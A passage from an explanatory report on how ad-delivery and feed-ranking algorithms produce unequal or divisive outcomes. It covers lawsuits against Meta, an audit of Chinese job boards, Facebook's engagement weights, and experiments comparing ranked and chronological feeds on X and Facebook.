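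Williams also rejected the Section 230 defence, but for a different reason from the California court's. She focused on the source of the alleged harm rather than treating Meta as a co-author of the ads. The centre objected only to Meta's decisions about who saw the colleges' ads, not to anything in them. Meta would have had nothing to deliver without the ads, but Williams followed an earlier D.C. ruling that this kind of connection is not enough for immunity.

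Her reasoning suits delivery cases better than the California court's, because it applies even when a platform adds nothing to an ad and does not ask advertisers for their preferences. But she is a trial judge, so her ruling does not bind other courts. There seems to have been no later ruling in the case as of late 2026.

### The federal retreat

State and local lawsuits have become more important because the federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and the EEOC then moved to close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September. The trucking charge may have been among them, unless the agency also treated it as intentional discrimination.

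Workers can still sue over disparate impact in employment because an executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress, but they now have less help from the EEOC. The agency can demand a company's records during an investigation, whereas private claimants usually have to get past a motion to dismiss before they can see internal data. Court supervision of Meta's housing ads was also due to end in June 2026.

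### What claimants have to prove

The same evidence can be enough for a ruling in one place and only a starting point in another:

| Law | What the claimant must show | Is intent necessary? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch equal treatment law | Facts that suggest indirect discrimination, which Meta must then rebut | No | Non-binding opinion against Meta |
| French law, as the Défenseur applied it | Unequal treatment of men and women in who sees job ads | No | Recommendation that Meta change its practice |
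| California's Unruh Act | Intentional unequal treatment based on a protected trait | Yes | Appeal court let the case proceed |
| D.C. human rights law, disparate impact | A specific practice that causes a disparity | No | Trial court let the case proceed |

The European complainants got non-binding rulings on whether Meta had discriminated. American claimants can win enforceable judgments, but disputes over immunity and proof make their cases take longer.

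Meta's strongest defence is that it predicts what people want and does not set out to exclude anyone. It also offered part of this defence after the 2021 job audit. If men click on mechanic ads far more often than women do, showing those ads mostly to men gets employers more applicants for their money and spares many women an ad they would ignore. Even Bannor accepts that using this information to pick ads can sound quite logical, but she adds that fitting a profile doesn't make someone qualified for a job.

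In California, the success of this defence may depend on what data the algorithm uses. If Facebook stopped using age and gender and relied only on behaviour, it could still produce nearly the same audiences, but a claimant would struggle to prove intent. In the Netherlands, that change alone would probably not protect Meta, because the Institute looked at the algorithm's effect and at whether Meta was monitoring it.

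A better argument for Meta in Europe would be that the skew is justified because matching ads to interested people is a legitimate aim and there is no reasonable way to do it more evenly. The second claim is hard to defend, since Meta built a system that delivers American housing ads more evenly and reduced reach only modestly. Meta could reply that men and women differ more in the jobs they want than in the homes they want, so balancing job ads would waste more of an employer's money. If this is true, Meta should be able to show it, because it extended the system to American job ads in 2023 and could publish what the change cost employers.

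## Unequal recommendations on job boards and in social feeds

Recommendation systems can also show people unequal opportunities when no advertiser is bidding for their attention. Employers pay job boards to list vacancies, but the boards choose which ones to recommend to each worker. Social feeds rank friends' posts that nobody paid to promote.

### Pairs of job seekers in China

Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, audited China's four largest job boards between July 2020 and April 2021. They used 2,240 invented profiles in pairs of one man and one woman, who differed only in sex and name. The two had equivalent education, experience and current jobs, and wanted the same kind of work in the same city. This matching controlled for qualifications, whereas an auditor who buys job ads knows little about the qualifications of the people who see them.

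About 88 of every 100 jobs recommended to one member of a pair also went to the other, and 12.4% did not. Some of that difference may be chance, since boards often spread good vacancies among users, and two identical men might also get slightly different lists. Zhang and Kuhn therefore checked whether the jobs shown only to men differed systematically from those shown only to women:

| Difference | Among jobs shown to only one of the pair | Among all recommended jobs |
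|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1.5% higher for men | 0.2% |
| Experience required | 7.2% more for men | 0.9% |
| Stereotypically female wording | 0.58 standard deviations more for women | 0.07 |
| Stereotypically male wording | 0.13 standard deviations more for men | 0.02 |

A standard deviation here measures how much the wording of job ads typically varies. To score the wording, Zhang and Kuhn took the 172 most common words and phrases in the ads and counted how many of four sources, including earlier studies and two surveys, identified each one as typical of ads for men or for women. Ads for jobs shown only to women more often mentioned patience, parental leave, flexible hours and the applicant's face or figure, while ads for jobs shown only to men more often mentioned leadership, night work and overtime.

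A 0.2% pay gap is tiny, but both members of each pair were looking for work in the same narrow occupation. The audit therefore measured only the sorting that remained after workers had named a specific kind of job, and could not detect a job board steering women out of engineering and into office administration.

### What the boards had to go on

A job board can base its recommendations on the text of profiles and vacancies, on how recruiters react to a profile, or on which jobs the worker applies for. Zhang and Kuhn separated the three by timing. They collected the first recommendations as soon as a profile became public, before anyone could react to it. They collected a second list two weeks later, to give recruiters time to view the profile. The invented worker then applied for the top ten jobs, and the researchers immediately collected a third list. They repeated the last two steps twice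 more, two weeks apart.

The first lists already contained nearly all of the gaps in experience and wording. The pay gap in those lists was about three-quarters of its overall size and no longer statistically significant. Because the profiles in a pair differed only in sex and name, the boards must have used one or both of these. Sex is more likely, since all four boards require it and Chinese law does not explicitly forbid matching software from using it.

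The lists then diverged, with the share of jobs shown to only one of the pair rising from 9.7% at the start to 12.2% after two weeks and 17.6% by the end. This share was higher for pairs whose profiles recruiters had viewed more often, which suggests that the boards were responding to recruiters. The gap in stereotypically female wording more than doubled, though the other gaps showed no clear trend. The invented workers applied for whichever jobs the boards listed first. A real woman might have ignored the stereotypical suggestions, and the system might then have stopped making them.

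The experiment doesn't cleanly separate employers' own preferences, taken from the text of their ads, from what the boards learned from behaviour. A board could have trained its text-matching software on years of applications and callbacks, then applied those patterns to a new profile on its first day. Comparing the early and later gaps isolates only what a board learned from reactions to this profile and from its applications. The first list already reflects everything else, including other people's past behaviour.

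Zhang and Kuhn leave open whether the ideal amount of bias is zero. The profiles they used did not mention working hours, so the boards were in effect using sex to guess who wanted flexibility. This saves time for a woman who wants it and makes the search harder for one who would rather travel or work nights. The researchers suggest that boards ask job seekers more about what they want.

### Quick choices and slow ones

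Feeds usually infer what people want from their behaviour rather than asking them. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, argue that these inferences depend on how much thought went into the behaviour. Psychologists have found that people tend to show more prejudice in snap decisions than in careful ones. A system trained on quick, habitual choices should therefore favour people's own group more than one trained on deliberate choices.

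Their model can be written as follows:

**Chance of a click = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−u × (1 − b)))**

Here *u* is how much the user values a post, and *b* is a penalty that applies only if the post's author belongs to another group. The penalty is larger when the user chooses quickly. Suppose a user values every post at *u* = 1, and the penalty is 0.1 for a careful choice and 0.4 for a hurried one. The user has a 73% chance of clicking on a post from their own group. The chance for a post from another group is 71% if the user chooses carefully and 65% if they are in a hurry.

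Ranking can magnify even the smaller gap, as in Facebook's ad auctions. If the posts are otherwise alike, every post from the user's own group will come first.

Agan and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to choose four films from a set of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. Others had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the unhurried choices and another on the rushed ones.

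| Participants | Preference for own group, unhurried | Preference for own group, rushed | Algorithm's boost to own group, unhurried | Algorithm's boost to own group, rushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 981 Americans | 1.4 points | 3.1 points | About 1 place | 2.7 places |
| 753 white American men | 0.8 points | 0.5 points | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

The first experiment fits the hypothesis. In the second, participants showed no statistically significant preference in either condition, and the estimate was slightly smaller when they were rushed. The algorithm trained on their rushed choices still gave their own group the bigger boost. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages out individual quirks, which makes a faint group difference easier to detect. But an algorithm can also pick up chance patterns in the choices it learns from. The second experiment is better evidence that ranking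 magnifies small differences than that rushing causes them.

### Facebook's feed and its friend suggestions

A test outside the laboratory used Facebook. Facebook's feed learns largely from how people react to posts as they scroll, while its "People You May Know" feature learns from whom they choose to add as friends. In a survey of 300 Americans, respondents reported giving more thought to friend suggestions than to posts.

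For the main test, 662 American users shared their screens over Zoom. For each of the first 60 posts in a user's feed, an interviewer recorded the poster's apparent race, and the user rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see the post. The researchers used a similar procedure for friend suggestions with 436 of these users. They then repeated the study with 200 people in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims instead of racial groups.

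Among posts that users rated equally, the American feeds placed those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. In India, posts by people of the user's own religion appeared 1.11 places higher. Neither country's friend suggestions showed a detectable bias. The American data rule out an advantage of more than about 0.19 places in friend suggestions, but the smaller Indian sample is consistent with one of up to 0.84.

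An advantage of one place in 60 was enough to offset a real difference in users' interest. In the American feeds, own-race posts that users rated in their bottom quarter appeared about as high as other posts from the next quarter up.

For 104 of the Americans, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race had written 45% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten that Facebook showed them and 60% of the ten they had last responded to. This suggests that the feed and the user's own habits can each make other groups' posts less visible.

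The feed and the friend suggestions differ in much more than speed, a weakness in the comparison that the laboratory experiments avoid. The feed ranks posts by existing friends, some of them close, while the friend suggestions rank people the user hasn't yet added. The bias in the feed remained when the researchers separated out posts by family members, but they could not account for every kind of closeness.

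Users also rated the two feeds differently, saying how much they wanted to see each post but how familiar they were with each suggested friend. The most obvious objection to the study is that white users, for example, might have overstated their interest in Black friends' posts to avoid seeming prejudiced. Agan and colleagues reply, convincingly, that participants did not know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 they asked had guessed. They add that the same dishonesty should have produced an apparent bias in the friend suggestions, which is less convincing because people have little reason to lie about whether they recognise someone.

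### Clicks and considered wishes

The hypothesis draws on a more general argument that people's behaviour is an unreliable guide to what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

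Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when the impulsive self lets go, and each item hooks the impulsive self with probability *p*. While the considered self is interested, each item is worth *v* on average. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. For someone who visits the platform, this gives:

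**Expected items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)**

**Expected benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)**

Take a feed with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1, and suppose the platform tries out different content:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
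| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third versions both double the number of items viewed, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other halves it. A platform that measures only the length of visits cannot tell them apart. In the last version, the considered self expects a visit to do more harm than good, so the user stays away altogether. The platform's engagement figures would rise steadily and then collapse without warning.

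The platform in this model tries to help its users but makes them worse off because it mistakes their behaviour for their wishes. Removing the profit motive would therefore not be enough to fix the problem. Engagement isn't always misleading in the model, because some content makes people better off when they consume more of it. Agan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to prejudice. If users scroll past other groups' posts out of habit, a feed that learns from their scrolling will be more segregated than one they would have chosen.

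Stated preferences, meaning what people say they want when asked, are arguably no more reliable than clicks. People may describe the person they would like to be, or give the answer they think an interviewer wants to hear. The wording of a question can also change the answer, as it did in the survey about food-benefit ads in San Diego. A click at least takes some of the user's time. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that surveys are noisy and produce far less data than clicks do, and Agan and colleagues concede that nobody can definitively know a person's true preferences. Treating what people want on reflection as what they really want is itself a value judgement, and someone who enjoys an evening of silly videos might reject it.

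But stated preferences can be useful alongside clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether changes that increase engagement also increase satisfaction in surveys, and relying less on engagement if they do not. Agan and colleagues propose using a small set of ratings to learn which kinds of post people click on more or less than they say they want to, then correcting the ranking for the difference. A platform without ratings could compare quick behaviour, such as pausing over a post, with slower behaviour, such as writing a comment.

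### LinkedIn users who changed their gender

In late 2025, many women on LinkedIn tested whether its feed favoured men. Telford reports in *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* that Megan Cornish's impressions quadrupled within a week of her making her profile seem more like a man's. When Rachel Maron, who runs an AI company, changed her gender setting to male and reposted material that had received fewer than 150 impressions, the repost received 30,717.

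An earlier test by Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans inspired some of these tests. They and two men published the same post at the same time. The women had more than 154,000 followers combined and the men about 9,400, according to The Independent. The campaign's petition, *Calling for Fair Visibility for All on LinkedIn*, gives each post's reach as a percentage of the person's followers, which was 0.6% for Gallop, 8% for Evans, and 51% and 143% for the men. This measure exaggerates the contrast, because a post that spreads a little beyond a small following gets a high percentage. Still, Gallop's post reached only about 800 people, while each of the men got several thousand impressions.

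Other people got different results. Cass Cooper, who is Black, saw her reach fall sharply when she presented herself as a white man, and it was even lower when she posted as a Black man. Some users of both sexes saw no meaningful change.

LinkedIn denied that its feed uses gender. Sakshi Jain, its head of responsible AI, said the company had examined some of the posts and found that gender and pronouns had not influenced their distribution, according to Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?* She added that LinkedIn runs internal tests to check that its feed does not systematically rank one group lower than another.

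The users' tests are weak evidence against this denial. Many tests changed several things at once. Cornish had also asked ChatGPT to rewrite her profile in more masculine language, and a woman who posted as "Michael" for a week adopted a blunter style. *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?* notes that joining a viral trend can attract attention, and that some participants were posting after a long break. Cornish and Gallop had started investigating after their reach dropped, when some recovery was likely anyway.

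Chance and selective reporting could explain the rest. Suppose 1,000 women change their gender setting and the change has no effect, but 5% of them happen to see their reach double that week. Those 50 women have a striking story to post, and most of the other 950 have little reason to say anything.

Readers might also respond differently to a man's name and photo, in which case the bias would start with them and the algorithm would pick it up from their responses. This can't explain the results of people who changed only the gender field in their settings, but those tests have the other problems too.

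LinkedIn's denial does not rule out a skewed feed, though. Like Netflix's film images, the feed could reflect a trait it never uses, for instance by favouring styles of writing that are more common among men. A LinkedIn researcher had already told Fortune (2020) that treating people the same way can still produce unequal outcomes. The 2021 audit that found little skew in LinkedIn's job ads did not test ordinary posts, so it doesn't show whether the feed treats them equally.

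The Chinese job-board audit suggests a better test. To find out whether the gender setting matters, researchers could randomly assign it across many similar accounts, publish equivalent posts for several weeks and change nothing else. A second experiment could vary only the writing style, to find out whether the feed or its readers reward a style associated with men.

A test of a feed would describe only how it works at the time. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* that LinkedIn now uses numerical summaries generated by a language model to recommend posts from people a user doesn't follow. A test run today might therefore give a different result from one run in 2025.

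## What engagement ranking promotes on Facebook and X

The responses a feed is optimised for affect what it shows everyone, whatever their sex or race. Feeds ranked by engagement have a reputation for spreading anger and division. That reputation rests on three claims: ranking changes what people see, people dislike the change, and the change affects society. Researchers can test the first by comparing a ranked feed with an unranked one, and the second by asking people whether they dislike the difference. To test the third, they have mostly changed people's feeds and measured their political attitudes, which covers only part of the effect on society.

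### The points Facebook gave each response

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that started conversations, especially among friends and family. Mosseri (2018), the head of the feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the change would reduce the reach of publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had found that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

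The company also had a commercial reason. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to report that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using the site. The two motives can go together, as one employee said in a training video: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

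Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the points for the first half of 2018:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, multiplying by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger could therefore earn nine points instead of 30.

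Facebook's staff had little more than a month to choose these point values. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful. They also used experiments to predict how many more posts people would write if they received extra likes or comments. The points therefore reflected both what people valued and what kept them posting, which could differ. Many people surveyed cared little about having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with enough added text earned 30 points. The points also did not depend on what a comment said, so a furious comment could earn as much as a kind one.

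### Two posts that swap places

Facebook had added five emoji reactions to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017 each was worth five likes. An invented example shows what happens when the company changes only the weight on anger:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of "love" | Chance of "angry" | Chance of a significant comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's new job | 20% | 2% | 0% | 0.5% |
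| Political story | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0.5% |

With the 2018 points, and leaving out closeness, the friend's post scores 0.20 for likes, 0.10 for love and 0.15 for comments. The political story scores 0.05 for likes, 0.15 for comments and an amount for anger that depends on the weight:

| Weight on anger | Friend's new job | Political story |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | **0.50** |
| 4 | **0.45** | 0.44 |
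| 0 | **0.45** | 0.20 |

The posts swap places once the weight on angry reactions falls below about 4.2. The order changes only because someone has judged an angry reaction to be worth less than before. The other weights still matter. If the political story had a 1.5% chance of a significant comment, it would score 0.50 even with the anger weight at zero, and would still rank first.

Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported similar cuts at Facebook in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Facebook lowered the weight on every emoji reaction to four in 2018 and 1.5 in 2020. In September 2020, it set anger to zero and raised love and sad to two. According to Metz, staff had also considered 0.5 for anger and asked the communications team which number was "more externally defendable".

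Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that Facebook gave all the new reactions the same weight, so it would be wrong to conclude that the company set out to reward anger. But treating them equally was a judgement, and staff disagreed about it. Some wanted to reduce the weight on anger because it was common on toxic posts and misinformation. Others replied that anger is a basic human emotion, and that posts provoking it might be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

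Angry reactions were also rare. In 2020, people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion times for "love" and 63 billion for "like". Even at five points each, angry reactions would account for less than 2% of the points from those three buttons. The five-point weight mattered mainly for the few posts that made a lot of people angry.

### What Facebook's staff found

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. After the company set the weight of angry reactions to zero, the data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while activity on the site did not change. This is fairly good evidence that the weights had affected what people saw. However, Facebook adjusted other weights at about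 the same time, so the change to angry reactions may not explain all of the improvement.

Reshares were a bigger concern. Facebook's researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". One proposal was to stop boosting posts predicted to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for political and health posts in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but, according to an employee's notes, would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI, even though Facebook had introduced that metric partly for the sake of users' well-being.

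High weights could also defeat Facebook's safety measures. Live video, which Facebook wanted to promote, could have a weight of up to 600. The company demoted some harmful posts by halving their scores. A typical post scored a few hundred, but a data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit and a few posts reached a billion. Halving such a score left the post at the top of the feed.

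Publishers and political parties told Facebook that divisive or negative posts did best in its feed. Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to the company in 2018 about the success of divisive posts. His example was a list of things that white people say, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it. Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% because of the change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

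These accounts suggest that ranking changes what people write as well as what they see, but they are hard to verify. BuzzFeed had reason to blame Facebook because its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs negative campaigns has reason to blame Facebook for them. A Facebook spokesman replied that some American partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

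### The posts that X's algorithm adds and removes

Facebook's documents came from inside the company, but outsiders can compare two versions of the same person's feed on X, formerly Twitter. X has offered both a ranked feed and a chronological one, which shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared ranked and chronological timelines for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked timeline while hiding them from the person. The researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the chronological timeline at the same moment, then showed participants both sets in random order. Participants rated the emotions in each tweet, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets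 like it. For political tweets, they also rated hostility between the two sides and how the tweet affected their view of each side.

The table gives the average difference between the ranked and chronological timelines, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
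| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of chronological ones. All the differences in the table were statistically significant, and GPT-4, a language model, gave the tweets' content broadly similar ratings. The algorithm seems to have promoted emotion in general, and anger much more than other emotions.

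The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, so the exact figures may not apply to everyone. The comparison may also understate the algorithm's influence, because people often follow accounts that the ranked timeline has shown them, and those accounts then appear in the chronological timeline too.

*Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár and colleagues, 2022) used the introduction of Twitter's ranked timeline in 2016 to study what the ranking promoted. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the study found that the algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company.

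Gauthier and colleagues found the same tendency under Musk. In summer 2023, they collected up to 100 posts from each of several hundred users' ranked and chronological feeds:

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
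| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The ranked feed's shift towards conservative posts was modest, and liberal posts remained more common in both feeds. Its reduction in news was much larger. Posts in the ranked feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average, as expected from a system that optimises for engagement.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 Americans, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in their feeds. Participants described their own values in autumn 2024, and a language model identified the values in their feeds. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings of values matched perfectly, and −1 that they were exact opposites. The values in posts from accounts that people followed had an average correlation of 0.30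 with their own values. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15.

The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat study the Republican figure was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause the mismatch. People tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, but Democrats often replied to posts that did not, perhaps to argue. This part of the study had only 961 responses from 149 people, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not tested this explanation.

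### How X ranks posts now

The explanation is plausible partly because the weights Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the value of a predicted like. According to helloai, in *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, a reply that the post's author engaged with added 75 points, while a report to the moderators subtracted about 369. One report could cancel out almost five of those replies. But an angry reply that led to an argument could count in a post's favour.

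The Grok-based version that X released in 2026 also counts some responses against a post. Its scoring is designed to increase positive responses such as likes and reduce negative ones such as blocks, according to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026). It chooses posts from followed accounts and the rest of the platform.

Outsiders can learn less from the code X released in 2026 than from the code it released in 2023. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that any political preference would now lie in the trained model, so nobody could find it by reading the code. The institute also expects the model to favour populist and right-wing posts because they attract so many reactions. Testing this prediction would require collecting feeds again, because the audits by Milli, Gauthier and Epstein all predate the 2026 release.

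### Whether people dislike their ranked feeds

People who use a ranked feed tend to use the platform more. A Facebook employee wrote in a 2018 presentation that usage dropped immediately wherever the company turned ranking off. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that the employee thought people liked ranked feeds better, but worried that ranking devalued friendship. People could add friends they hardly cared about, because the system would hide most of those friends' posts.

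As Kleinberg and colleagues argue, though, heavy use is poor evidence of satisfaction. When Facebook surveyed users in summer 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined. The Twitter audit, which offers more precise evidence, found that participants slightly preferred the ranked timeline's tweets overall but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline. The complaint that people dislike what engagement ranking shows them is therefore well supported for political content but has little support for the feed as a whole.

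Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, of the 20 or so they had rated. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ranked one. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The new timeline had less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Readers' views of the other side were not significantly better than with Twitter's ranking.

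With political parties, stated preferences favoured the user's own side more than engagement did. This complicates the argument of Agan and colleagues, who found that Facebook's feed favoured people of the user's own race or religion more than users' stated preferences did. People may be ashamed of avoiding another race but willing to avoid another party. Having only 20 tweets to choose from may also have affected the result, because few of them were polite posts from the other side. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one made the timeline much less hostile without adding more posts from the reader's own side.

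A less divisive feed can be less pleasant to use. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rankings designed to promote constructive posts or reliable news. On average, people using them reported slightly worse experiences than people with the platforms' ordinary feeds. The two rankings that contributed most to this difference added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes, which may have displaced posts that users valued.

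### Switching the algorithm off and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. The change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms. But the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Related experiments that limited reshares, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political ads did not reduce polarisation either.

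These results are good evidence that a few months without the algorithm would not make people noticeably less partisan. They don't show that the algorithm never had any influence, because the participants had already been using it and its effects could have lasted after the researchers switched it off.

Gauthier and colleagues tested this on X by turning the ranking algorithm on for some users and off for others. For about seven weeks in 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or chronological feed. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the ranked feed was a change for them.

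Among these users, switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved some opinions to the right. About 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33% to 41%. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions, although that part of the experiment included three times as many people. Neither switch changed partisanship or affective polarisation.

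The researchers attribute this to people following accounts they discover through the algorithm, then continuing to see them after it is turned off. Among users who had started on the chronological feed, 12% of those who switched followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8% of those who did not. This could also help explain the 2020 results on Facebook and Instagram. Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users. They were older and more educated, for instance. Adjusting for such traits didn't change the results, but these users may also have differed in ways that nobody measured.

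### Changing which political posts people see

A chronological feed changes almost everything at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one kind of post. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only users' exposure to posts that expressed partisan hostility or opposition to democratic norms. They recruited 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. A browser extension used a language model to find these posts, then moved them down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

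After a week, people who saw fewer of the posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 0-to-100 scale, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The posts also affected how angry and sad people felt while using X, but this effect had faded by the final survey. Likes, reposts and time on the site did not change significantly.

The experiment by Stray and colleagues ran much longer, from September 2024 to February 2025. It had 9,386 participants and changed the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of those in its five experimental groups. Across all five rankings, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds and time on Reddit by 12. If these results hold more widely, X could make its feed less divisive without users spending less time on it.

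The reduction in polarisation was only just statistically significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes that the researchers tested. They found no effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news. Still, the result is close to that of the shorter experiment on X. Together, the two results are reasonable evidence that the choice of political posts can slightly affect how people feel about the other party. They don't contradict the 2020 experiments, which tested cruder changes.

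A shift of one or two degrees in a survey does not establish a wider change in society. Each experiment altered the feeds of a few thousand people at most, so politicians and publishers kept writing for everyone else. If a platform changed its ranking for all its users, writers would adapt. Stray and colleagues expect this to strengthen the effect, because a feed that rewarded constructive posts would encourage people to write more of them. Facebook had hoped for something similar in 2018 when it rewarded conversation between friends, but publishers learned that arguments about race produced more comments.

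## Feeds ranked by values that someone has declared

A platform could score posts for what they express, such as care for other people or contempt for political opponents, and say openly which of these it wants to promote. It would then not have to reward comments and hope for friendly ones. Scoring posts this way was hard when software could count clicks but not interpret posts. A large language model can now rate a post against a written definition.

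### Moving hostile posts down

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce hostility between supporters of rival parties. They took a list of eight anti-democratic attitudes from political scientists, including support for partisan violence, opposition to working with the other party and distrust of people in general. Two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts from 1 to 3 on how strongly they would promote each attitude, so a post's total could range from 8 to 24.

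In March 2023, 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans took part in an experiment. One group saw no feed, and the others spent an average of seven minutes reading 60 posts in a mock feed. One version of the feed put the posts with the highest totals at the bottom, and another replaced them with pro-democratic posts. Compared with a feed ranked by engagement, putting those posts at the bottom reduced hostility towards the other party by 0.25 standard deviations, and replacing them reduced it by 0.20. If hostility follows a bell curve, the average reader of the feed with those posts at the bottom was less hostile than about 60% of the engagement feed's readers. Neither version reduced engagement or satisfaction.

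GPT-4, following the same rating instructions, produced totals that correlated with the researchers' own at 0.75. In a second experiment with 558 people, ranking by GPT-4's totals also reduced hostility by 0.25 standard deviations. But both experiments used feeds containing only political posts and measured attitudes minutes later, so the effect in ordinary use could be much smaller.

Piccardi and colleagues applied the method to people's own X feeds in the experiment that *Science* published in November 2025. The experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024. The browser extension recorded a baseline for three days without changing the feeds, then re-ranked them for seven. It classified a political post as hostile if the post expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. About a tenth of the posts people saw during the baseline met this definition.

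| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in hostile posts seen, compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
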